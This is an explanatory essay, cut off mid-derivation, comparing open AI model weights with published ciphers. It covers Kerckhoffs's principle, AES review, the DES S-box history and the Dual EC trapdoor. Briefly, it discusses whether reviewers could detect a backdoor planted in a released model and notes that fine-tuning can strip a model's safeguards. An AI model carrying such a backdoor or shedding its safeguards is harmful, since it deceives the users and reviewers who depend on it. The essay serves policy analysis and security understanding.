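# Kerckhoffs's principle and whether open model weights resemble a published cipher

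## Kerckhoffs's principle and its use in the dispute over open AI models

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris and published the rule in a French military journal in 1883. Cryptographers have since gone further by publishing their ciphers so that strangers can attack them, and a cipher that survives earns trust. Companies that release AI models for anyone to download have borrowed this argument. They say that outsiders can check such a model, so it should end up safer than one that a single company keeps to itself. Whether the argument applies to AI models depends on what the principle requires and on what is available to a model's reviewers.

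### Cipher, algorithm and key

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into one that only the intended receiver can read. Its algorithm is the procedure, which is the same for everyone who uses the cipher. Its key is a short secret value that selects one of the many scramblings the procedure can produce. In one very old cipher, the algorithm is "move every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places", and the key is the number. ATTACK becomes DWWDFN with the key 3 and FYYFHP with the key 5. The receiver, who knows the key, moves the letters back.

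An enemy who captures the instructions but not the number can easily find it, because only 25 keys are worth trying. The cipher was safe only while the enemy did not know the method. Having more keys helps less than one might expect. If the key is a whole scrambled alphabet, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but the letter that stands for E still appears most often, which lets the enemy work out the rest. Claude Shannon estimated in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that about 50 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one plausible message.

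### What Kerckhoffs asked for

Kerckhoffs wrote for an army that relied on code dictionaries, books in which numbers or groups of letters stood for words and phrases. He had a low opinion of the cryptography of his day. He relates that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch from a military attaché reached the French War Ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to read it without the key, and the officer succeeded a few hours later.

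Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set six conditions for a cipher that many commanders would have to share for years:

1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not in mathematics.
2. It must need no secrecy.
3. Its key must be easy to remember and to change.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. One person must be able to carry and operate it.
6. It must be simple to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

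Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three of his six requirements, but that the first three were in dispute. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that the first three have lasted, while computers have made the last three largely irrelevant.

The condition now known as Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a system demand no secrecy and that it can fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs applied this to the material part of a system, meaning its tables, dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that when many people hold a secret apparatus, any battle in which one of them fights may expose it, even if none of them is a traitor. He had an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, where a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza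 and Lérida. He thought fear of such losses more or less confined ciphers to commanders in chief.

The condition about the key requires that correspondents can share and remember it without written notes, and can change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs called this essential but warned against relying on it. Some authorities excused weak ciphers by arguing that an army could always change keys, and he answered that this advantage was deceptive in a long campaign.

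One condition defines which part of the system the enemy may have, and the other complements it by requiring the rest to be small enough to guard and easy to replace after a leak. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalises them to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe think that people who quote the principle often forget the replacement clause. The clause matters for AI because a released model has no obvious counterpart to a key.

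Shannon stated the idea mathematically. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, one for each key, each with a probability that the sender will choose it. A sender with key *i* turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and a receiver who knows *i* recovers M = Tᵢ⁻¹E. In the alphabet cipher above, T₃ is the shift by three places. Shannon then assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every transformation and its probability, and lacks only the index *i*. Cryptographers call this assumption Shannon's maxim.

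Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and he gave two replies. First, doubt about the method can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use, the choice among them is the first piece of the key, and usually a small one. Second, the assumption that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, though "in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually discover any system. Shannon also noted that a cipher family with only one member gives no secrecy, since the enemy and the intended receiver then know the same things.

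In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computer systems in general. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (relevant page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*) lists a principle of "open design": the design should not be secret, and protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than attackers' ignorance. Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons: many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it, sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purposes, and secrecy is unrealistic for a widely distributed system. A footnote records a dissent, mostly from people used to military work. They accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but still wanted to hide the design, on the grounds that this makes an attack harder and more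 likely to be detected.

### Three claims under one name

That footnote shows how much room there is between positions that people often run together when they invoke Kerckhoffs:

- Design the system as if the enemy already knows it.
- Publish the system.
- Published systems become safer, because other people study them and report what they find.

Under Petitcolas's definition of Kerckhoffs's principle, everything except the key "should be considered public knowledge". This limits what a designer may assume, but it doesn't require publication, so an army can follow it and still lock the manual in a safe. The same is true of the second of Kerckhoffs's six conditions, read alone.

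Kerckhoffs went further a page or two later. He told the War Ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, pupils could pass on to anyone, and neighbouring countries could copy if it suited them. This is advice to publish, or close to it. He also defended the printing of attacks. He wrote that exposing weaknesses a foreign enemy might otherwise exploit was no disservice to France, and that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away. His concern there was the competence of the army's own officers. The modern idea that a cipher gains strength or trust because outsiders have tried and failed to break it is different and needs its own evidence.

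The case for publication needs evidence partly because the case for secrecy is stronger than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that the intuition behind obscurity is "in a technical sense *correct*". If a designer builds in every good protection and also keeps the design secret, attackers must first work out how the system works. Publication removes this small advantage, so it improves security only if reviewers' contributions outweigh the loss.

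That requires competent people to examine the system and tell flaws from sound choices, and someone able to fix or replace it afterwards. Cryptographers met these conditions in the public contest that produced AES, today's standard cipher, but such conditions are not guaranteed. Saltzer and Schroeder, whose early argument for open design is often quoted, also set out a principle of "economy of mechanism". Errors that open an unwanted way into a system do not show up in normal use, because normal users never try the improper paths. Finding them takes techniques such as line-by-line inspection of the software, and for those to succeed, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "a small and simple design is essential".

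### What an AI developer publishes

Suppose someone estimates the price of a flat as *a* times its floor area plus *b* times its number of rooms. This formula is the model's architecture, a short description, written by a person, of how the model combines its numbers with an input. The numbers *a* and *b* are its weights, also called parameters. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts them step by step until the formula fits a list of past sales. A large language model also has a fairly short architecture, but it has billions or even trillions of weights. Training sets them from enormous quantities of text and other data. In the flat-price model, *a* is the price of an extra square metre, but a single weight in a language model rarely has a meaning of that kind.

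An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the data and code that produced them. Whoever has the weights can run the model or train it further for other purposes, which is known as fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) names two consequences: nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can get round its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The file that users download consists mostly of weights, which no programmer wrote. People still often call such models "open source", a software term for programs whose human-written code anyone may read and change. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), a blog essay that stays neutral on whether governments should restrict such models, introduces them as being like open-source software, where the creator offers the raw code for download.

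### How the argument entered AI policy

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a letter defending the company's decision to release its Llama models. He argued that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinise them, and cited the security record of open-source software. He also thought that wide deployment would let "larger actors" hold smaller bad ones in check. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* (2024) contrasted this passage with the view of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Hinton said that open source works well for operating systems but that AI models are fundamentally different because people cannot scrutinise them in the same way. Zuckerberg was more guarded in a new post a year later, citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a reason for Meta to be careful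 about what it releases (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

The argument returned with much stronger backing in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Twenty-five organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, on 24 July. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and by August the letter had more than a hundred signatories.

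Most of the letter is about competition, cost and control over one's own systems. The safety argument takes up only a paragraph or two and centres on a comparison with open-source software. The signatories say such software has shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", so AI safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models. They say that outsiders with the weights can inspect and modify a model, examine its behaviour, run benchmarks, attack it to find failures (red-teaming), identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that many teams can repair the problems found. They add that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

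The activities on this list have different requirements. Benchmarks and much red-teaming require only black-box access, in which a reviewer sees inputs and outputs. A company can grant that access without releasing any weights, though it can also limit or withdraw it. Inspection requires white-box access, in which the reviewer also sees the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input). Finding a flaw by inspection also requires some way to work out what those numbers mean. On repair, the signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A developer can publish a corrected model, but this does not change the copies people already have.

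### Amodei's objections

Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private, was the most prominent company that did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticized the software comparison a year earlier, on a July 2025 podcast (transcribed in The Singju Post's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, 2025). He said that people can read the source code of open-source software, whereas "here we can't see inside the model", so many of the usual benefits, such as many people adding to one another's work, do not quite carry over. He called the whole question of openness a "red herring".

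Amodei made this remark after an interviewer asked whether free models might take Anthropic's customers. He was explaining why that did not worry him, not discussing safety review. Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because someone who has the weights can see every number in the model and record every activation. Amodei partly acknowledged this in the same answer, when he said that cloud services increasingly let customers do many of the things that weights make possible, and that Anthropic was looking at ways to let them study activations too. Hinton's narrower point, that seeing the numbers differs from reading a program, is still correct. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, went beyond Amodei's words by presenting the remark as a claim that open-source development of AI is currently impossible. The same article includes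 a reply from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, that lobbying against open source would make AI "less safe and secure". Both companies have money at stake, so their confidence is weak evidence.

Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published three days after the 2026 letter, is more conciliatory. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses, and give customers more control. But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a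 weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He added that open models may carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor their use, and release cannot be undone. But he wanted that settled by mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

In 2025 Amodei objected that people cannot see into a model, but in 2026 he was mainly worried about what people might do with one. These concerns are separate, since criminals could do harm with an open model that reviewers understood perfectly, and a harmless model could still be impossible to review. Only the first concern bears on the comparison with a published cipher, and there the two sides mostly discuss different things. The signatories describe access, meaning who may obtain, run and change the weights. Hinton's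 objection concerns reviewability, meaning how far outsiders can reach justified conclusions about a system's properties from what its developer has published.

With a cipher, the gap between the two is narrow because the published document is short and written for people to read. Hall and colleagues find much in the history of computer security that applies to AI, but they also identify transparency problems that other security-critical systems do not have. An open-weight release gives access. But suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a downloaded model contains a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The reviewer has every weight and can run the model as often as the budget allows. Can the reviewer reach a justified yes or no?

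## How a published cipher is reviewed

Cryptographers face a similar question about AES, the cipher that web browsers, Wi-Fi routers and bank cards use. They want to know whether it has a weakness that would let someone read messages without the key. They have had the complete design since 1998 and still cannot prove that it has none. But they can answer several narrower questions exactly, they largely agree on what would count as such a weakness, and they have a rough measure of how close anyone has come to finding one.

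### The contest

In January 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it wanted a replacement for DES, a government cipher from the 1970s whose tables had come without a public explanation. It invited comments on the rules and held a workshop about them before formally calling for ciphers in September. According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), entries had to be unclassified, publicly disclosed and free of royalties worldwide. They also had to encrypt blocks of 128 bits (zeros and ones) under keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST's criteria ranked security above cost and practical matters such as flexibility.

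In August 1998 NIST announced fifteen candidate ciphers for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), proposed by entrants from twelve countries. Nearly 200 researchers met in Rome in March 1999 to discuss them, according to Dworkin (1999). In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Serpent, Twofish, and Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Another round of review ran until 15 May 2000 and produced 37 conference papers and 136 sets of comments, all of which NIST posted online. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as the AES in November 2001.

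NIST relied on outside cryptographers to search for weaknesses. Many had a strong motive because they had entered their own ciphers. Twofish's designers, for example, filed *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection* (2000) on the day the comment period closed. The MARS team warned that RC6 depended mainly on one operation, which it called a "single point of failure". Other reviewers showed that the lookup table in MARS lacked some of the properties its designers had required, and that an estimate in the MARS specification was wrong. The Twofish team found that an attack it had reported on a shortened Twofish didn't work. None of these findings broke a cipher. Reviewers could tell that the MARS table fell short of its requirements only because the designers had published them.

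By the end, nobody had reported an attack on any of the five finalists. NIST chose Rijndael, although it thought that Rijndael and RC6 had an adequate margin of security and that MARS, Serpent and Twofish had a high one. One critic worried that Rijndael's mathematical structure might someday help an attacker. NIST recorded this concern, but also noted that a fairly simple structure may have made the cipher easier to analyse in the time available. It concluded that Rijndael would provide good security for the foreseeable future and run reasonably fast on many kinds of machine. Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that judging the security level of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

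### One round of AES

AES places the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid. (A byte is eight bits, so it has 256 possible values.) It then scrambles the grid in rounds, each with four steps:

1. Replace every byte using the S-box, a fixed table with 256 entries.
2. Shift the second row one place to the left, the third row two places and the fourth row three. Bytes that fall off the left end return on the right.
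3. Mix each column by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, so that every new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. Add a round key, which means flipping each bit of the grid wherever the round key has a 1. This operation is called XOR, written ⊕.

With a 128-bit key, the cipher runs ten rounds after an initial key addition, and the last round leaves out the column mixing. Longer keys use 12 or 14 rounds. A short routine expands the user's key into the round keys.

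NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) gives the encryption procedure in 14 lines of pseudocode and the key routine in 18. The full specification of the algorithm, including two ways to decrypt, takes about 15 pages. It contains few fixed numbers, mainly the S-box, the small matrices for mixing columns and ten constants for the key routine. Even the S-box can be generated from a formula, so the table is only a convenience. The formula treats the 256 byte values as a finite field, a number system in which every element except zero has an inverse. For each table entry, it takes the inverse of a byte, recombines the bits in a fixed pattern and adds a constant. NIST (2023) improved the document's wording and diagrams but didn't change the algorithm.

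The designers also published a design rationale. Daemen and Rijmen (2001), in *Rijndael*, explained to programmers how their choices make the cipher resist the attacks known at the time. For instance, inversion gives the S-box provable resistance to one major type of attack. Deriving the S-box from a formula also leaves less room for a hidden trapdoor, and the designers added that anyone who still suspected one could replace the S-box.

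### A calculation that anyone can check

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The difference between two blocks is their XOR, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ. The attacker looks for a difference later in the encryption that appears more often than it would by chance. If the attacker can predict the difference just before the last round, they can test guesses at the last round key.

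Of the four steps, only the S-box makes such predictions uncertain. Adding the round key leaves the difference unchanged because both messages are combined with the same key, which cancels: (x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y. Shifting rows only moves the difference around, and mixing columns changes it in a way that the attacker can compute without knowing the messages.

The S-box turns the bytes 00 and 01, written in hexadecimal, into 63 and 7c, which differ by 1f. The inputs 02 and 03 also differ by 01, but their outputs, 77 and 7b, differ by 0c. To find the attacker's best odds, a reviewer takes each of the 255 non-zero input differences and counts how often each output difference appears across all 256 inputs. That is 65,280 cases, which a laptop can work through in well under a second. Nasr and Carlini, two Anthropic researchers, note in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure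 of its S-box* that every count is 0, 2 or 4. So the S-box turns a given non-zero input difference into a given output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶.

An attacker therefore wants as few active S-boxes as possible, meaning S-boxes whose inputs differ between the two messages. An inactive S-box doesn't lower the attack's chance of success, since equal inputs always give equal outputs. The column mixing limits how few S-boxes can be active. If a column contains any difference, at least five of its eight bytes (four before mixing and four after) must differ. For example, one differing byte before mixing produces four after it. A reviewer can confirm this rule by checking that none of the mixing matrix's 69 square submatrices has a determinant of zero.

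From there it takes only counting to show that any four rounds in a row contain at least 25 active S-boxes:

- Pick a column that carries a difference through the mixing in round 2. Say *p* of its bytes differ before mixing and *q* after, so *p* + *q* is at least 5.
- The row shift in round 2 gathered those *p* bytes from *p* different columns, so at least *p* columns carried a difference through the mixing in round 1. The row shift in round 3 scatters the *q* bytes into *q* different columns, so at least *q* columns carry one through the mixing in round 3.
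- That makes at least five columns, and each has at least five differing bytes, counting before and after its mixing. Each of these bytes belongs to a separate active S-box: in rounds 1 and 2 for the first mixing, and in rounds 3 and 4 for the third. Five times five is 25.

A differential trail lists the differences between two blocks at every step of encryption. Over four rounds of AES, a trail's probability is at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Only 2¹²⁷ pairs of blocks have any given difference, so even an attacker who encrypted every possible block would have only about one chance in eight million of seeing any pair follow the trail. AES has at least ten rounds.

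This is a strong result from a few pages of public text, and nobody has to trust the designers to accept it. But it has two gaps. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the round keys are independent and random, while AES derives them all from one key. A trail is also only one route from a starting difference to a final one. An attacker cares only about those two differences, and if many trails connect them, the trails' probabilities add up.

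The attacker can also specify only which bytes differ, not what the differences are. The best attack on a seven-round version of AES uses such a pattern, with 1, 4, 16 and 4 bytes differing in successive rounds, for a total of 25 active S-boxes, the minimum. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because the pattern covers an enormous number of trails at once. The calculation also concerns only one family of attacks. Nobody has proved that finding an AES key by any method must take anything like 2¹²⁸ steps.

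### What counts as a break

Without a proof of security, cryptographers need to agree on what counts as a break. They usually define it as any attack that takes less work than trying all the keys. For a 128-bit key, that search takes 2¹²⁷ encryptions on average. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years. An attack that took 2¹²⁰ encryptions would also be impractical, but it would still be a break. This strict definition lets cryptographers identify a flaw long before anyone can exploit it and leaves the designers little room to explain it away.

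*Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), a study for NIST, lists "biclique" attacks that find a 128-bit key of the full ten-round cipher in about 2¹²⁶ encryptions. Under the strict definition, which counts any attack faster than trying every key, AES has been broken since 2011. But a biclique attack still goes through all the keys and only saves part of the work on each, so it can gain only a small constant factor. Mouha classes these attacks as weaknesses because they do not apply to every cipher of the same size, but finds that they leave the cipher's strength unchanged when the work is measured in elementary operations instead of whole encryptions.

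The definition also has to state what the attacker can do. Normally the attacker may choose messages and see them encrypted under one unknown key. Mouha lists an attack on all 14 rounds of AES with a 256-bit key that takes only about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. However, it requires encryptions under several unknown keys whose mathematical relation is known. Software that picks each key at random prevents this attack.

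### The security margin

Most attacks on AES are attacks on versions with fewer rounds. A seven-round version is a different cipher, and Nechvatal and colleagues accepted that an attack on it need not imply anything about the full one. But cryptanalysts usually build on such attacks, and attacks improve over time. The number of rounds not yet broken, known as the security margin, therefore gives some idea of how much attacks can improve before they break the full cipher.

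NIST listed several reasons not to rely on this margin. A simple cipher attracts more attackers in a short contest, so it can look weaker than an obscure one. It was unclear whether to count MARS as having 16 rounds or 32. Many of the attacks needed so much data and memory that trying every key might have been easier. Still, outsiders can track the margin for decades. The counts below leave out biclique and related-key attacks.

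| Key length | Rounds in full AES | Rounds attacked in the count by Nechvatal and colleagues, 2000 | Rounds attacked in the count by Mouha, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10 | 6, or 7 with nearly every possible block | 7 |
| 192 bits | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 256 bits | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Mouha concluded that two decades of public attacks had not shown AES to be significantly weaker than NIST expected when it chose the cipher. This conclusion is strongest for 128-bit keys. The versions with longer keys each lost two rounds of security margin, which leaves a margin of three or four rounds across all key lengths. Cryptographers have not agreed on a minimum margin, though Mouha writes that one round would be risky.

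In July 2026 Nasr and Carlini published the first improvement in 13 years to the leading seven-round attack. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found the improvement. Meet-in-the-middle attacks like this one start with a huge table of everything the middle rounds can do. The attacker then guesses a few bytes of the key to strip away the outer rounds, and looks for a match in the table. The new version requires guessing eight bytes instead of the nine needed in 2013, because it compares fingerprints of the data that stay the same whatever the ninth byte is.

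It can do so because the S-box comes from a formula. The critic who distrusted Rijndael's tidy mathematics in 2000 therefore had a point, though so far a small one. The running time fell from 2⁹⁹ to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴, but the attacker must still obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages, and the attack still reaches only seven rounds. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson pointed out that Mythos had found no stronger attack, let alone one on the full cipher. He thought this failure might matter more than the success.

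Nobody can run an attack of this size to test it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the model needed a week to find the attack and that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. They proved one part in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran the whole attack on a miniature AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called it a small increment and doubted how much of the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. Reviewers who disagree about such a result can still be examining the same few steps.

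### Where public scrutiny fell short

AES is the best case, and other published designs have done much worse. Most of the failures come from public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Digital signatures use similar pairs of keys. These schemes need a mathematical problem that is hard for everyone except the private key's holder. Green observes that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and that too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure no good attacks remain. Ciphers like AES don't need a problem of this kind, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

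The starkest example is SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST contest for public-key methods that would withstand quantum computers. Its central idea had been public since 2011, and it had reached the contest's fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack in July 2022 that broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. The attack used a 1997 theorem from a branch of mathematics that few cryptographers knew well. The algorithm itself has no rounds, so reviewers could not see a security margin shrinking beforehand. The contest was still effective in one respect, because NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard.

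HAWK, a signature scheme in another NIST contest, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when Mythos found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's key strength. Aumasson more cautiously says that, for one version with a target of 128 bits of security, it lowers the estimate to at most 108 bits and, more speculatively, to as little as 81. By either account, HAWK has probably lost its chance of becoming a standard. Green found it worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics, just a more thorough use of familiar tools, and reviewers had evidently done less work than two years of review would suggest.

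Some evidence suggests that the amount of earlier study matters. Mythos also attacked LEA, a cipher for small devices that is an international standard but has been studied far less than AES. The best earlier attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds took about 2⁸⁶ steps and 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, which made it impossible to carry out. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. On AES, it only slightly improved an attack that remained impossible to carry out. The comparison is rough because the two ciphers also differ in design, and Anthropic was still studying the LEA result when it announced it.

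Reviewers can also miss weaknesses in how a cipher is implemented. During the AES contest, they considered attacks that measure how long a computer takes to encrypt, but they thought table lookups were safe from these attacks, which is false on machines that keep recently used data in a fast cache. Mouha writes that such an attack can recover the key from a vulnerable program in minutes, although the algorithm itself is no weaker.

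The most serious case is also the hardest to assess. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and, the companies wrote, "have always existed". They named no algorithm. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Those standards replace older public-key methods, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography and not in AES, though this is an inference.

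The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to the new standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these discoveries prompted the agency's warning. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they strongly support the government's call, and both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

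In the same statement, the companies defend their search for weaknesses by noting that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Yet they are keeping their methods secret, with good reason, since publishing them would help attackers before everyone else could switch. The secrecy means that other cryptographers cannot yet check the result or look for the same flaw elsewhere.

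### Which ingredients did the work

SIKE, HAWK and AES were all published with specifications and design reasons that experts could read, so publication, a short text and stated reasons cannot by themselves explain why AES is trusted. A short text let rival teams argue about exactly the same object, and stated reasons let them check the 2⁻¹⁵⁰ calculation or catch the mistake in MARS, but neither guaranteed that someone able to find a flaw would look where it was.

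The strict definition of a break made it clear that SIKE had been broken, and it also made small advances against AES worth pursuing. A cryptographer who speeds up an attack on seven rounds of AES can publish a paper and build a reputation, even though no message is at risk. This incentive kept good people working for 25 years on a cipher they could not break, and each partial result gave later researchers a better place to start. There is no comparable definition for AI models, so a reviewer who finds no problem cannot easily say what the model has been shown to resist.

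The time a cipher has been public is evidence of its security only to the extent that people have spent it trying to break the cipher. SIKE's central idea lasted eleven years, but relatively few people understood the mathematics that eventually broke it. Rivals had a reason to attack AES from the start, and a generation of specialists with well-developed techniques followed them. More recently, a capable AI model worked on AES for a week and got no further than seven rounds. This record justifies considerable confidence in AES, although one new idea could still overturn it.

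## Published constants whose origin is unexplained

An unexplained constant is a number in a published design that comes with no checkable account of how the designers chose it. Reviewers of AES could check its S-box against a formula and the designers' stated reasons, but other official standards contain constants without any such explanation. Outsiders can test an unexplained constant against every attack they know and still be unable to tell whether someone chose it to strengthen the cipher or to bypass it. Cryptographers have argued about such constants since the 1970s.

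### The DES tables

The US government published DES, a cipher IBM had designed, for comment in March 1975. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the government had asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which also breaks foreign codes, to help evaluate it. DES relies on eight S-boxes, each a table of 64 entries that turns six bits into four. Anyone could read all 512 entries, but Walter Tuchman, the main designer, said at a public workshop that he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement he had not previously known. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the tables or added a trapdoor for its own use.

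The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports that a 1977 workshop found DES sound, but that participants complained they could not assess it fully because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive things it had learned during testing. The committee concluded that the NSA had helped indirectly with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design. Because the full study was classified, anyone who distrusted the NSA had to trust the committee instead.

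Better evidence came from outside around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that follows differences between pairs of messages. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), the attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages against the real DES, 2³⁸ if the same eight tables are reordered, and only 2¹⁸ to 2²⁰ if random tables replace them. Someone had apparently prepared DES for an attack that was not yet in the open literature.

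Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), writing that the team had known the technique by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful attack and deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. The paper lists the criteria. One requires that changing a single input bit of an S-box change at least two of its output bits, which spreads differences through the cipher. Another allows no more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference to produce the same output difference, so each active S-box multiplies the probability of a differential trail by at most 1/4.

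The designers also identified the attacker's most promising pattern, which has three active S-boxes in every second round and none in between. They arranged the tables so that each active round follows the pattern with a probability of at most 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. The attacker needs the pattern to hold in six such rounds, and 234⁶ is about 2⁴⁷, the number of messages that Biham and Shamir needed.

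Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can test the tables against his criteria with a short program. He would not tell Biham and Shamir, however, whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team knew. In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay write that how the tables were generated is still a mystery. Their own program takes about a minute to produce a set that meets all eight criteria and is better than the originals at resisting linear cryptanalysis, an attack that became public later.

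Nobody has found a trapdoor in the DES tables. DES became obsolete because of its 56-bit key, which critics had called too short from the beginning. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that could find a key in four and a half days on average. The Senate committee had found that the NSA persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, so the critics were right to worry about the agency's influence, even if they were wrong about the tables.

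### Dual EC and the secret multiplier

Cryptographic software needs random numbers, for instance to make keys. A pseudorandom generator stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long supply of numbers. It keeps a secret internal state, which it updates each time it produces output. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later output. In June 2006 NIST issued a standard with four of these generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which the NSA had supplied.

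Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding two of its points to get another. Adding *s* copies of a point P together gives *s*P. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has 77 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from P and *s*P. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego, the best attack on NIST's P-256 curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

The standard specifies two points, P and Q. When the state is *s*, the generator does two things:

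1. It calculates *s*Q and outputs the point's x-coordinate, without the first 16 bits.
2. It calculates *s*P and makes that point's x-coordinate the new state.

Suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. From the output, this person reconstructs the point R = *s*Q and multiplies it by *d*:

*d*R = *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

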